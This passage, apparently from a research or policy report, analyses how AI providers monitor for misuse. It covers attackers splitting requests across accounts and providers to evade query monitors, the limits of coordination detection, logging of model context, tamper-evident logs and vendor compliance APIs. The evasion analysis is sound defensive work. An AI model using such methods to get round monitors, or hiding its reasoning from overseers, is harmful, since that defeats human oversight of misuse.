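Monitoring worked better when few benign users wanted the same parts as the attacker. With one benign request for each of the attacker's, the attacker got past the running-summary monitor 40% of the time on the first attempt and 84% of the time when given five attempts. This supports the earlier point that a provider is most likely to stop a project that includes a part almost nobody else needs.

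The poor results of the language-model monitors are weak evidence about what a well-funded provider could build. Their judge had only 2 billion parameters and read at most 400 characters of each request. Nearly all the benign requests opened with a background passage longer than that, so the judge never reached the question. The policy with exact knowledge of what every request supplied is more informative, because even it had to block over a fifth of the matching requests.

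### Are the limits reasonable?

Whether 22% is too much depends on how much of a provider's traffic consists of matching requests. They are a small part of it, and in one of the replays they made up 0.061% of benign requests. According to an appendix to the paper, the policy with exact knowledge would then stop every attack while blocking about 0.0155% of all benign traffic, or 1,550 requests in 10 million. That is lower than the 0.05% of live traffic that Anthropic's classifiers for chemical and biological weapons refused. In another replay, where matching requests made up 5% of the traffic, the policy would block about 1.3% of benign traffic.

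Sun and colleagues object that adding unrelated traffic makes a monitor that blocks many legitimate answers appear to block few. They have a point, since a security researcher who loses a quarter of her answers gains nothing when other people's requests for recipes are answered. But a provider facing a serious enough harm might accept that loss, or offer verified researchers another route. The theorem doesn't justify the 1% limit, which is a choice.

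In the full collection, each part had between 10 and 53 benign requests for every one from the attacker, so a request for that part had roughly a 2% to 9% chance of being the attacker's. That is above the 1% filter threshold in the earlier example, so a provider that weighs mistakes as in that example should refuse all these requests. In real traffic the ratio might be thousands to one, and the same provider should then answer them. Nobody outside the providers can check the ratio, because public data don't show who combines answers.

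### Are new identities really free?

The theory also assumes that an attacker can open any number of accounts with nothing to connect them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that getting the accounts is easier than keeping them anonymous. It describes three Chinese AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 at once. Anthropic still connected the campaigns through network addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and synchronised timing, with some help from other companies that had seen the same actors.

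These are only the campaigns that Anthropic caught, so we can't tell from them how many others went unnoticed. They were also large, together involving over 16 million exchanges. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with retries, attacks needed only three to six accounts on average. If an untraceable account cost $100, that many would cost a few hundred dollars, while 24,000 would cost $2.4 million. Raising the price of untraceable accounts therefore deters large campaigns more than small ones.

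Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, who proposed the buffer of suspicious prompts, point out in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) that switching accounts costs money and may itself look unusual. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks for accounts that people might otherwise throw away.

### Searching for coordination

If the accounts are unlinkable, a provider can still look for groups of accounts whose questions are correlated. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested this by planting 50 cooperating accounts in weeks of real chatbot conversations. Monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost nothing. A monitor that compared accounts caught undisguised distillation campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. A small model trained on answers from campaigns that escaped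 every detector kept at most 42% of the improvement that a detectable campaign gave.

However, the planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of each group examined. When their share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reasonably free of false alarms. Fifty such accounts among 100,000 real ones would be 0.05%.

The difficulty is that ordinary users also coordinate. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts may send similar prompts from several accounts. Innocent groups that ran a standard mathematics test through the model set off one of Khilar's monitors in about 80% of weeks, as often as distillation did. If an innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign in a share π of weeks, and the monitor may raise a false alarm in at most a share α of them, it can catch no more than

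α/π

of the campaigns. With a 1% limit on false alarms and an innocent lookalike in one week out of ten, that is 10%.

Brown and colleagues had more success with their clustering monitor, but the results are compatible because the innocent traffic differed. In Brown and colleagues' test, it consisted of general programming and web tasks, and the policy forbade all exercises in exploiting software, so a cluster of requests that resembled parts of an exploit was already good evidence of a violation. Sun and colleagues surrounded each attack with requests from innocent people who wanted the same parts. Clustering should therefore help most with unusual parts, and least with the everyday code that a phishing site shares with other websites.

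### Requests that never arrive

An attacker can also divide his requests among several providers, so that each provider's log is complete but holds only some of the parts. Defense One (2026) quotes a US government advisory on distillation campaigns against Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. The campaigns' operators sent requests through the providers' own APIs, through cloud companies and through resellers that automatically obscure information about the user. A provider may therefore lack the details it needs to link even the requests within its own traffic.

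Other work never reaches a provider. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and running it on their own computer creates no log for a company to examine. In the experiments by Brown and colleagues, the weak model that planned the attacks was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that a real attacker could run privately.

As open-weight models improve, an attacker has to send fewer parts of a task to a provider. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight and closed models in July 2026. On short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched those released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put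 the lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, at six to seven months.

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on what is compared. Epoch AI found that the lag in general abilities averaged four months between January and May 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones, which developers can't train on. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking at its release, but found it still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

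A model that lags by half a year can still enable serious attacks. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for about $1,000 each. AISI points out that the developer of an open-weight model can't monitor private copies, ban their users or withdraw them, and that people can often undo the training that makes the model refuse.

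### Evidence from outside the requests

The two-worlds argument stops applying once the provider has information that differs between the worlds. The most direct kind is reliable linkage, through identity checks, payments or an account's reputation. Even partial linkage can help. When Khilar's monitor started with 30% of a campaign's accounts identified, it could use their questions to find 96% to 100% of all the campaign's accounts, although this test assumed ideal thresholds and a known campaign size. A few accounts linked by a shared payment card could therefore make the query log far more useful. Such checks also exclude some legitimate users and reduce privacy for the rest.

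Authorisation can limit what anyone collects, even if the provider never works out why they want it. Scoped authorisation gives a user or agent permission for a particular job, with a limit on what it may do. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) shows that separate limits for each job are not enough. If each task may use up to B of a resource, such as money or records, someone who splits the work into n tasks can use up to nB. If the accounting firm lets its assistant export 20 client files per task, the former employee could take 1,000 files in 50 tasks. A monthly limit of 40 files per employee would hold him to 40 a month for each employee's password he had.

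Records of tool execution help when the parts are combined somewhere the provider or deployer can observe. If an agent assembles A, B and C in the provider's workspace and runs the program against a server, the record shows who combined them and what happened next. If the attacker instead copies the answers to his own machine and assembles the program there, the record won't include the assembly or anything that follows.

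Evidence from victims can fill part of that gap. If investigators find the finished program on a hacked server, a provider that has kept its logs can search them for the program's parts and identify the accounts that received them. This comes too late for the first victim, but the provider can close those accounts and use them to look for other accounts before the next attack.

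## What would a complete record of model context contain?

A search of that kind works only if someone recorded the right information before the attack. Developers mostly keep logs to diagnose slow or broken software, so a typical entry might show that a model call took nine seconds but not what the model read. To investigate misuse, investigators must be able to reconstruct what the model received, where each part came from, what the model and its tools did, and whose request started the work.

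### What to record at each stage

Zhang and colleagues describe an eight-stage workflow in which new context enters at stages 1, 2, 3 and 6. They propose what to log for 14 kinds of threat, from prompt injection to data leaks. Most of the table comes from their lists, and it includes only items that would help against misuse.

| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| 1. The application receives a message | The text and any files, the time, the account, the session and the input filter's decision |
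| 2. It looks up the available tools | The tools it offers the model, and what this user may do with them |
| 3. It sends the combined prompt | The full prompt in order, with the origin of each part; identifiers for documents and memories; the versions of the system prompt and the model; the model's settings |
| 4. The model plans a tool call | The model's response, the tool it chose and the arguments it wrote |
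| 5. The application runs the tool | The arguments it used, the result or error, the permission check and any human approval |
| 6. It builds a new prompt | The tool results it added, and whatever it removed or summarised |
| 7. The model writes its final answer | The original answer and the output filter's decision |
| 8. The application delivers the answer | What the user received, where else the answer went and any later reversal |

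A complete record would include the origin (provenance) of each part of the prompt, which helps an investigator tell misuse from prompt injection. A log that saves the prompt as one block of text can't show whether an instruction to upload the client folder came from the employee or from an invoice.

For retrieved documents, Zhang and colleagues would record an identifier, the rank in the search results, the source, author and age, and a hash of the passage. A hash is a short string computed from a text that changes with even a small edit, so an investigator can use it to check whether the passage now on file is the one the model received.

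The model's version and settings help explain odd answers, because providers update their models and sampling involves chance. Even with the same version and settings, rerunning a prompt can give a different answer, so the record has to include the original answer. It should also name the model the application requested and the model that answered. These can differ when a provider passes flagged requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with Fable 5.

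Zhang and colleagues argue for this kind of monitoring but do not test it, so their paper does not measure which fields matter most. In an experiment by Copty and colleagues, a classifier did much better with a short profile of an agent's job than with the agent's raw configuration, which suggests that a longer record is not automatically better.

### Signs of misuse

For misuse in particular, Zhang and colleagues list six things to monitor:

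- near-copies of requests that the system has already refused
- sudden changes in what a user seems to want, such as a move from general questions to sensitive data
- unusual values in a tool call, such as a payment far above the normal amount
- users with few privileges who trigger highly privileged actions through the agent
- the share of high-impact actions that went ahead without a recorded approval
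- the time between an action and its reversal, since quick reversals suggest that the automation is misfiring or that someone is exploiting it.

Detecting each sign requires particular fields in the log. A monitor can recognise a near-copy of a refused request only if the log keeps refusals as well as answers. It can measure the time between an action and its reversal only if the log links the two.

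Most of these signs would not reveal the theft at the accounting firm. The assistant never refused the former employee, and the colleague's account he used was authorized to open the client folder. Nobody reversed the transfer, because nobody noticed it. His move from questions about clients to a copying script might look like a change of intent, but so might routine IT work. The unfamiliar server address is the best clue. A missing approval would also stand out, if the firm required one before files could leave.

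The list also mixes misuse with other problems. Zhang and colleagues' example of unapproved publishing is an agent that posts a false story from a poisoned news source, which is a prompt injection.

### Joining the records

The eight stages may run in several programs, each with its own log. A trace can link the stages because the entry for each step, called a span, includes the trace's identifier and the identifier of the step that caused it. An investigator can follow these identifiers from a suspicious command back to the user's message.

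Recording model context is easier if every program uses the same names for the same things. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* proposes common names. The record of a model call, called a span, must name the operation and the provider. It should also include the requested model, the model that answered, the settings, the number of tokens and, if the application has one, the conversation's identifier. Retrieval and tool calls have their own spans.

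Holloran (2026) reported on December 4 in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* that every part of the conventions still had the status "Development", which means that field names can change.

They also leave out message content by default. Prompts, answers and system instructions are often large and sensitive, so a developer has to choose to record them. The same applies to tool arguments, tool results, search queries and the list of retrieved documents. With the default settings, a trace of the theft would show that the assistant called a model and ran a command-line tool, when it did so and how many tokens it used, but not the request, the command or the destination.

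For live systems, OpenTelemetry recommends saving the content in a separate store and putting a reference to it in the span. This suits misuse investigations, because security staff could search the traces freely and open the content only with permission. However, the specification has yet to define a common format for those references.

The fields for model calls, retrieval and tools include none dedicated to recording the end user, a filter's decision or a person's approval. Developers can add their own fields, but other companies' software won't be able to interpret them.

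Another problem is that many tracing systems keep only a sample of traces. That is enough for finding slow software but not for investigating rare events, because nobody knows in advance which traces will matter. If the accounting firm kept a random 10% of its traces and the theft produced three, the chance of keeping all three would be 0.1³, or one in 1,000, and the chance of keeping at least one would be about 27%.

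Adopting the conventions also doesn't make an application emit complete traces. Someone has to connect each programming framework to them, which takes substantial engineering time, according to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026). OpenTelemetry is testing whether AI agents can do much of the work. Vendors have started to help. Smith (2026) reported in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic had added trace export in public beta.

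### Work passed between agents

A trace links events by cause and effect, but a job can continue after that chain breaks. The copying script runs every night, and each run may start a new trace with no link to the conversation in which the assistant wrote the script. An agent can also hand part of a job to another agent on a different system with separate records.

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, call the missing link a delegation, meaning the authority a user gives an agent for a job. They work at Splunk, which sells software for analysing logs. In one of their examples, an agent reads a document, searches a Slack channel, reads a second document, posts a draft summary to the channel and writes a report. The log shows the same user and agent throughout but splits the events into five traces. An investigator could read them as one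 job, as two jobs divided by tool, or as five.

The proof generalises the example to any log of at least two events produced by two jobs. The events can be assigned to the jobs in more than one way. If the log doesn't record which job each event belonged to, and nothing in it depends on that, every assignment produces exactly the same log. Two jobs could have divided the five events above in 15 ways.

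This comes close to saying that a field left out of a log can't be recovered from it. Timing and subject matter can still provide clues, as with the three accounts that might belong to one attacker. The paper's six-event example fails because the two groupings it compares are identical, but the proof does not depend on it.

The proposed remedy is a gateway between agents and their tools. When a user starts a job, the gateway creates an identifier and ties it to the user's verified login. It then adds a record to each tool call. The record has seven required fields: the time, the event, the job, the user, the agent, the tool and the type of action, such as read, write or share. If an agent passes work to another, the new job's record identifies the parent job, so a search for the original job also finds all the work delegated from it. The gateway labels a call that arrives without a job identifier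 "unknown", so an investigator can't mistake it for a call that didn't need one.

Mishra and Sharad argue that a session identifier, though simpler, is not enough. Helper agents run their own sessions, retries can open new ones, and a session number alone does not show which session started which.

The older methods were tested on simulated activity by 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, in which only 60% to 80% of events carried a trace identifier. In a workflow with many parallel searches, grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a job's events, and the median job was split into 35 disconnected pieces. In a workflow with many retries, it recovered a median of 4%, and the median job was split into 55 pieces.

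In the third workflow, where agents handed work to other agents, grouping events by trace recovered the median job in full. It did so because the simulation gave each of those jobs a single connected trace, so the test shows little about the handovers that motivated the paper. Grouping events by time also recovered the median job in full in all three workflows, but the recovery measure does not fall when a method includes events from other jobs.

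The gateway is designed to recover every event that passes through it, so its complete recovery of those events is not an empirical finding. The simulation was set to route only about 80% of tool calls through it. The gateway adds little overhead, at least on a small scale. In a trial with real tool calls, it added 247 bytes to each event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. Ten million events would need about 2.5 gigabytes of extra storage.

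The gateway's records contain no prompts or answers. They can show that a job read 1,000 client files and shared them with an outside server, but not what the user asked for or whether he meant harm.

### The client folder in three records

The table shows what three kinds of record would hold if the former employee had the assistant run his script.

| Record | What it holds | Questions it can answer |
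|---|---|---|
| Text only | The request and the script | What did someone ask for, and what did the model write? |
| Text with session history | Also his questions about wealthy clients and access logs | Does the request fit the rest of the session? |
| Full trace | Also the account, the documents retrieved, the command, the server's address, the result and any approval | Did the script run, which files left, where did they go and whose account sent them? |

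A reader can't tell the theft from the backup using the text-only record. The session history gives a reason for suspicion, but an employee preparing for an audit might also ask how long the firm keeps its access logs. The history also doesn't show whether anyone ran the script.

An investigator with the full trace can compare the server's address with the one in the firm's backup policy. A monitor could make the same comparison before the transfer if it reads the tool's arguments at stage 5. It could not at stage 1, because the request does not name the server.

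The trace would still identify the wrong person, because the former employee logged in as his colleague. To correct that, the firm would need other evidence, such as where the login came from or where the colleague was at the time. If the former employee copied the script and ran it himself, the trace would end when the assistant delivered its answer. Only the firm's file server or network equipment could then show that the files had left. The full trace also needs a job identifier that the scheduler passes on with each nightly run.

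### What is hard to record

Part of the context may be on a computer that the deployer can't inspect. Some services keep the conversation on the provider's servers, so the application sends only the newest message and a conversation identifier. Unless the deployer has saved the earlier turns, its trace contains the identifier but not the earlier text. If the provider also compresses old turns into a summary that it doesn't return, even a complete set of saved turns won't show what the model read. For applications that do the compressing themselves, Zhang and colleagues recommend tracking which earlier turns still contribute to the prompt, since a turn can still influence the model through the summary.

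Documents and memories also change. Suppose the firm moves its backups to a new server in June and updates the policy. An investigator who checks a May transfer against the policy in July finds the new address and may mistake an honest backup for a theft. The record therefore needs the version the model read. For memory, Zhang and colleagues would log every change with its author and a hash of the new value, and tag each answer with the memories the model used. A hash can confirm that a surviving copy is the right one, but it can't restore a lost text.

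In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) add that memory can carry material from one user to another. A complete record of one person's session may therefore need to include part of someone else's.

Size becomes a problem in long tasks, because the application usually sends the earlier context again with every call. If each call adds m tokens and the application removes nothing, then saving the full prompt for n calls takes

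m × n(n + 1)/2

tokens. With 2,000 new tokens per call and 40 calls, that is 1.64 million tokens, although only 80,000 of them are new. Saving each piece once and recording the order in which each call used the pieces avoids most of the repetition. It does not help with a single huge input, such as a long video. Tracing systems also limit the size of a field, so a prompt stored directly in a span may lose its end.

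The model's reasoning is the part of the record a deployer is least likely to have. Many models write out steps before they answer, but a provider may return only a summary, or an encrypted version that the deployer can't read. Even the provider's record can have gaps, because models may do some of their reasoning without writing it down. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. For misuse by people, missing reasoning probably matters less than a missing tool call, because reasoning is mainly evidence about the model, while requests and commands are evidence about the user.

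### Tamper-evident logs

Someone who steals files may also try to edit the log. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang say that defenders must protect the integrity of logs, and they count insiders with privileged access to those logs among the possible attackers.

A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable by chaining its entries together. The system calculates a hash for each new record rᵢ from the record itself and the previous hash:

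hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ).

If the theft is record 500 of 10,000 and someone removes the server's address from it, hash 500 and every later hash change. The last hash then no longer matches the copy the firm sent to its auditor the night before.

The outside copy is essential because someone who controls the whole log could recalculate the 9,501 affected hashes in a moment, and the altered chain would look consistent. Records written since the last copy lack this protection, so the firm should send copies often. A 1999 design by Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey partly protects these newer records by securing each entry with a secret key, which the computer then replaces and destroys. An intruder who takes over the computer can't convincingly rewrite earlier entries, because the keys for them no longer exist there.

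None of this ensures that a record is true. If the logging system writes that the colleague requested the script when someone else did, the chain will preserve the wrong name. Mishra and Sharad reduce a related risk by having the gateway supply the important fields and treating anything the agent adds as an untrusted hint, but their gateway would still accept a stolen password.

A chain can't show that the record is complete either. It breaks if someone deletes an entry from the middle, but not if an action never passed through the logging system. Mishra and Sharad note that their gateway can't directly detect a call that bypasses it. At best, an investigator might notice that a tool the agent should have used produced no events.

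## What has been proposed for model APIs, and what do they expose today?

A deployer can record most of what its own software sends to a model, but it depends on the provider for records of everything else, including what its staff type into the provider's app. In 2024, security specialists proposed a standard way to get these records. The proposal never became a standard, but the large providers have built their own products, which differ considerably in what they show.

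### One interface for every model

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), a non-profit that publishes guidance on cloud security, has proposed an "LLM Observability & Trust API". *Enhancing AI Reliability* (Bregkou and Buker, 2024) developed it from an idea of Nico Popp's. The API has two hooks, which are points where a program sends a copy of its data to another program. OnPrompt() copies the model's input, and OnOutput() copies its output. Either copy can carry context, which the CSA would like to include the user, device and location.

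The copies go asynchronously to a company's existing security tools, so the model answers without waiting for anyone to read them. The tools can search the copies for leaked data or keep them for an investigation. Bregkou and Buker wanted model providers, cloud companies and customers to develop one version of the API that would work on every platform.

The proposal's weak point is that the context is optional. A provider could support both hooks and deliver only the request and the script, which aren't enough to distinguish the accounting firm's backup from the theft. The proposal also has no hook for tool calls or document searches. These would appear only if OnPrompt() copied the full combined prompt rather than the user's message, and Bregkou and Buker don't specify which it copies.

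They promised a white paper with more detail, but none seems to have appeared. Campus Technology's *Cloud Security Alliance* (2024) describes a report on language models that the CSA released less than four weeks later, and that report is about authorisation.

### Beside the request or in its path

The usual alternative is an inline control, such as a proxy or firewall that every request has to pass through. Bregkou and Buker argue that inline controls cause friction, are hard to deploy and may not keep up as models grow. They give no measurements, but if an agent calls a model 40 times during a task and each check takes half a second, the user waits an extra 20 seconds. Someone also has to decide what happens when the proxy fails.

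An asynchronous record avoids both problems, but it can't stop an answer that has already been sent. It therefore can't filter harmful content, which is one of the needs the CSA itself lists. A company that adopted the Trust API would still need a filter in the path of the request.

Asynchronous monitoring can prevent some harm, provided that

delivery time + review time < time until the harm.

Suppose the former employee asks for his script at 4 p.m. and schedules it for 2:14 a.m. If the record arrives in ten minutes and an analyst needs an hour to review it, the firm can cancel the script long before it runs. But if he has the assistant copy the folder immediately, a two-minute transfer will finish before the record arrives.

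Anthropic's *Inference hooks* announced an inline check in August 2026 for organisations on its Claude Enterprise plan. According to the documentation, also titled *Inference hooks*, when an employee submits a prompt, Anthropic sends the conversation transcript to a server that the customer or its security vendor runs. By default, the server has five seconds to answer "allow" or "deny", and a denied request never reaches the model. Tool results go through the same check before they return to the model. An optional setting adds another check after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs.

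If the firm's staff had been using Claude Enterprise, that last check could have stopped the theft, because the firm's security server would have received the destination address before the transfer.

The check doesn't cover the whole conversation. Anthropic never sends system prompts, tool definitions or images to the customer's server, and the server doesn't check the model's answers. Each request repeats the whole conversation, so the server receives earlier answers with the user's next message, but it never receives the last one. If the former employee stopped after getting his script, the server would have his question but not the script.

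False alarms also do more harm when each request repeats the conversation. If the server checks the whole transcript, one false alarm will make it deny every later message too, until the user removes the flagged text or starts a new conversation. The customer can try the system without this risk in a "shadow mode", which records verdicts but blocks nothing.

If the server fails or takes too long, the customer's settings determine whether Anthropic blocks the request or lets it through uninspected. Blocking requests can halt an office's work, while letting them through leaves a gap in the defence until the fault is fixed. A company that only wants records can have its server store each transcript and always answer "allow". This is about as close as any current product comes to the CSA's OnPrompt() hook, except that the model still has to wait for the server's reply.

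### Access for auditors and researchers

Zhang and colleagues make a demand related to the CSA's, but on behalf of researchers rather than companies that buy AI services. Outsiders usually can't inspect the environment in which a closed model works, so they can't check where its context came from. If a system leaks something it shouldn't, an outsider may be unable to tell whether its prompt leaked or its safety training failed. Zhang and colleagues call on cloud companies to offer "controlled observability interfaces", which would give researchers the minimum they need without revealing how the model works inside. Their proposal is one paragraph long and doesn't specify who would qualify or what the minimum is.

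Proposals for model APIs build on a debate about audits. An auditor with black-box access can send a system questions and read its answers, but can't look inside. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need more. Auditors with access to the model's weights and activations can mount stronger attacks, study how the model reaches its answers and test how further training would change it.

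*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box access provides evidence about the specific system under audit, works for any kind of model and is less risky than handing over the weights. Auditors can also repeat a query as often as necessary, and the paper argues that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice.

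That guarantee seems too strong when context affects a model's answers. An auditor who queries the model directly doesn't have the accounting firm's system prompt, documents or tools, so the same question could get a different answer inside the firm's assistant. The guarantee is more plausible if the auditor tests the finished assistant.

Investigating misuse poses a larger difficulty, because it requires records of use, which more access to the model doesn't provide. Both papers are mainly about testing what a system would do. Even an auditor with every weight of the model couldn't tell whether anyone had used it to steal client files last May, because using a model doesn't change its weights. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to receive information about how a system is deployed, which is closer to what an investigation needs. So far, vendors have built records of use mainly for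 their customers.

### What customers can get

OpenAI launched its Compliance API on July 18, 2024, the day before the CSA published its proposal. OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes time-stamped records of conversations, uploaded files, memories and users, which a company's workspace owners can download or pass to a security product.

In December 2025, OpenAI made this part of a larger Compliance Logs Platform, which publishes append-only log files whose existing entries nobody can alter. Conversations moved to the new logs in March 2026. OpenAI explains that the older interface returned the workspace as it was when the request was made, so investigators might not see a chat that someone had already deleted.

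Anthropic's Compliance API also covers agent sessions as well as chats. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Compliance API integrations*, enterprise customers can get transcripts of sessions with Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, including the content of tool calls. This part is still in beta. Activity feed entries can include the user's email address, network address and browser, so the feed supplies some of the user, device and location data that the CSA wanted.

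The three big cloud companies, which host models for developers, can instead copy requests and answers into storage that the customer controls. AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* documents this for Bedrock, Amazon's model-hosting service. Google Cloud does it in the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI. The default logs on Microsoft's Foundry leave out inputs and outputs, according to Elastic's *Microsoft Foundry Integration*. To get them, a customer has to route its traffic through a separate gateway, Azure API Management, and turn on message logging there.

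The table compares what each product gives the customer.

| Product | Who can read it | Prompts and answers | Tool calls | Delivery | Retention | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Compliance Logs Platform, for ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Customer's key holders and connected security tools | Yes | Separate logs for apps, Codex and custom agents | Files, within minutes | 30 days | Customer needs a key |
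| OpenAI audit logs, for the developer API | Customer's key holders | No, only administrative events | No | On request | No fixed period | No |
| Anthropic Compliance API, for Claude Enterprise | Customer's key holders and connected security tools | Yes | Yes, in session transcripts | On request | Depends on the Claude product | No |
| Anthropic Compliance API, for the developer platform | Customer's key holders | No, only administrative and file events | No | On request | Nothing from before activation | No |
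| Amazon Bedrock invocation logging | People with access to the customer's storage | Yes | Those that appear in prompts and answers | Batched files or log events | Until the customer deletes the logging configuration | No |
| Google request-response logging | People with access to the customer's database | Yes | Those that appear in prompts and answers | Database entry at about the time of the answer | In the customer's own database | No |
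| Azure API Management gateway | Gateway administrators | Yes, up to a chosen size | Those that appear in prompts and answers | Sent to Azure Monitor | In the customer's own log workspace | No |

### Applications built on developer APIs

Anthropic and OpenAI give their customers far more information about employees' use of a chat app than about software that calls the model directly. Anthropic extended its Compliance API to developers in March, but only for events such as creating an API key or downloading a file (*Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API*, 2026). OpenAI's audit logs similarly record failed logins, new projects and changed settings, but not requests to the model or its answers (*Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*).

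This gap affects the accounting firm's assistant, and its extent depends on where the firm buys the model. Suppose the assistant runs on Claude. On Anthropic's developer platform, the firm has to rely on its own logs of the conversation. If it uses Claude through Bedrock and has turned logging on, the full request and answer are saved in its own storage. Google can also log them, but for Claude this works only on regional endpoints, not the global one.

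The missing vendor log hardly matters for a company with one assistant and careful developers. But a large company might have 50 teams with their own API keys, and its security staff would depend on every team to write good logging code. They would need that code most when a developer was misusing the model, and that developer could leave it out.

The cloud logs also have gaps. Bedrock logs calls made through one of its endpoints, but AWS warns that it doesn't currently log the same kinds of call made through another. A log entry holds up to 100 kilobytes of the prompt, and anything longer goes into a separate file in Amazon's S3 storage. At about four bytes per token, that limit is roughly 25,000 tokens, so an agent that adds 2,000 tokens with every call would pass it on the thirteenth call. If the firm had set up only CloudWatch, the other place Bedrock can send logs, it would apparently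 lose the content of every prompt from then on.

Google does not log a request and answer that together exceed 10 megabytes. It also lets customers save money by logging only a fraction of requests, which would cause the same problem as keeping one trace in ten.

Bedrock automatically records which identity in the customer's AWS account made each call. When an assistant serves the whole office, the recorded identity will often be the assistant's. The employee's name appears only if the developers pass it along, for instance in an optional tag field. Google's log table has no dedicated column for the caller. The firm might therefore have the full text of the request for the copying script without knowing whose account it came from.

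### Different formats

The CSA wanted every platform to use one format, but there are now at least five. OpenAI provides files of log entries, sorted by event type, which customers can download with a short script (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic returns records in response to queries. Amazon writes compressed files or log events, Google writes to a database table, and Microsoft sends gateway logs to its own monitoring service.

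The formats also differ in what they record. To follow one employee across three products, someone might have to match an email address in Anthropic's feed with a role name in Amazon's logs, then find the same person in Google's table, where only the text of the requests may identify her.

OpenTelemetry's conventions could reduce this work, but few of these products use them by default. Google Cloud can add a copy of each record in OpenTelemetry's format on request. Anthropic can stream events from Claude Code and Cowork, including prompts and answers, in the same format, though it recommends the Compliance API for retrieving session content.

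In practice, security companies do much of the translation. Anthropic lists more than 50 products that connect to its Compliance API, and OpenAI lists 13 integrations with its own. This is fairly close to the "security ecosystem" the CSA hoped for, except that each vendor has to write a separate connection for each provider, and these connections can't add data that the provider leaves out.

Inference hooks have a published format that any security company can support, and according to Anthropic's announcement, customers can use the servers that already check their other tools. Another provider could presumably adopt the format. For now, the hooks work only with Claude Enterprise, and not on Amazon's or Google's clouds.

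### Records that start too late

Most of these logs are off until the customer turns them on, and they don't cover earlier activity. If the accounting firm learns in July of a theft in May and enables logging that day, the logs won't cover the theft.

According to Anthropic's *Access the Compliance API*, only an enterprise organisation's Primary Owner can turn the API on. Other owners can create keys for their own organisation, but administrators can't see the page. Such limits are reasonable for a tool that can read everybody's chats. But the Primary Owner may be hard to find quickly during an incident, so a security team should arrange access beforehand.

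OpenAI keeps its enterprise logs for 30 days, so a customer that wants them for longer has to keep downloading copies. A firm that made its first download on July 10 would get records going back only to June 10. It would miss the May theft, even though the log had recorded it. Fivetran's *OpenAI Compliance Platform*, the documentation for a product that copies these logs into a company's own database, describes the same limit for conversations, logins and Codex.

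With the present settings, the customers most likely to have a record are those that already expected trouble. Retaining logs by default for a short period, such as 30 days unless the customer declines, would help companies that had never thought about keeping them. This wouldn't suit everyone, since a log of every prompt is itself sensitive data.

### When the customer is the attacker

All the products in the table deliver their records to the customer, so a company can use them to investigate its own staff or the users of its application. The records don't help anyone else when the customer is the attacker. For example, the group that used Claude Code for espionage could have turned on every log available to it, but only the group could have read them.

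In such cases, the useful records are the ones the provider keeps for itself. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs of API use may contain prompts and answers, except where terms such as zero data retention apply. Customers can't read these logs through the audit log, so a deployer may have no copy of a conversation that its provider still has.

If a customer reaches a model through a cloud company, the model's developer may not have those records either. But Google's documentation says that for some advanced models, certain developers require a tamper-proof log of prompts and answers, which Google shares with their trust and safety teams in real time. The documentation lists Anthropic as the developer and uses Claude Fable 5 as the example in its instructions. The customer must first consent to an addendum on AI safety, and Google blocks sharing by default for projects inside a protected network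 perimeter.

This is an asynchronous record, like the one the CSA proposed, but it goes in the other direction. Anthropic can use it to connect activity on Google's cloud with activity on its own platform, where the same attacker may have other accounts. The arrangement doesn't cover activity on Amazon's or Microsoft's clouds, or in other developers' models.

None of these products lets academics, victims or the police look anything up. Zhang and colleagues asked for such access for researchers, but the vendors have built keys for owners and administrators instead. A company that finds an AI-written program on its server must first work out which model might have written it, and the program's text may offer few clues. If the company guesses OpenAI but the attacker used Claude through Google, OpenAI can search its logs in good faith and find nothing.

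## What must an organisation be able to do with the records?

Even with a perfect log, the theft at the accounting firm would go ahead unless somebody noticed the unfamiliar server, had the authority to cancel the script and did so before it ran. Zhang and colleagues want companies to treat security failures as a normal part of running AI applications. Many companies already do this for laptops and servers, with dedicated teams that watch the machines continuously and follow set procedures when something goes wrong.

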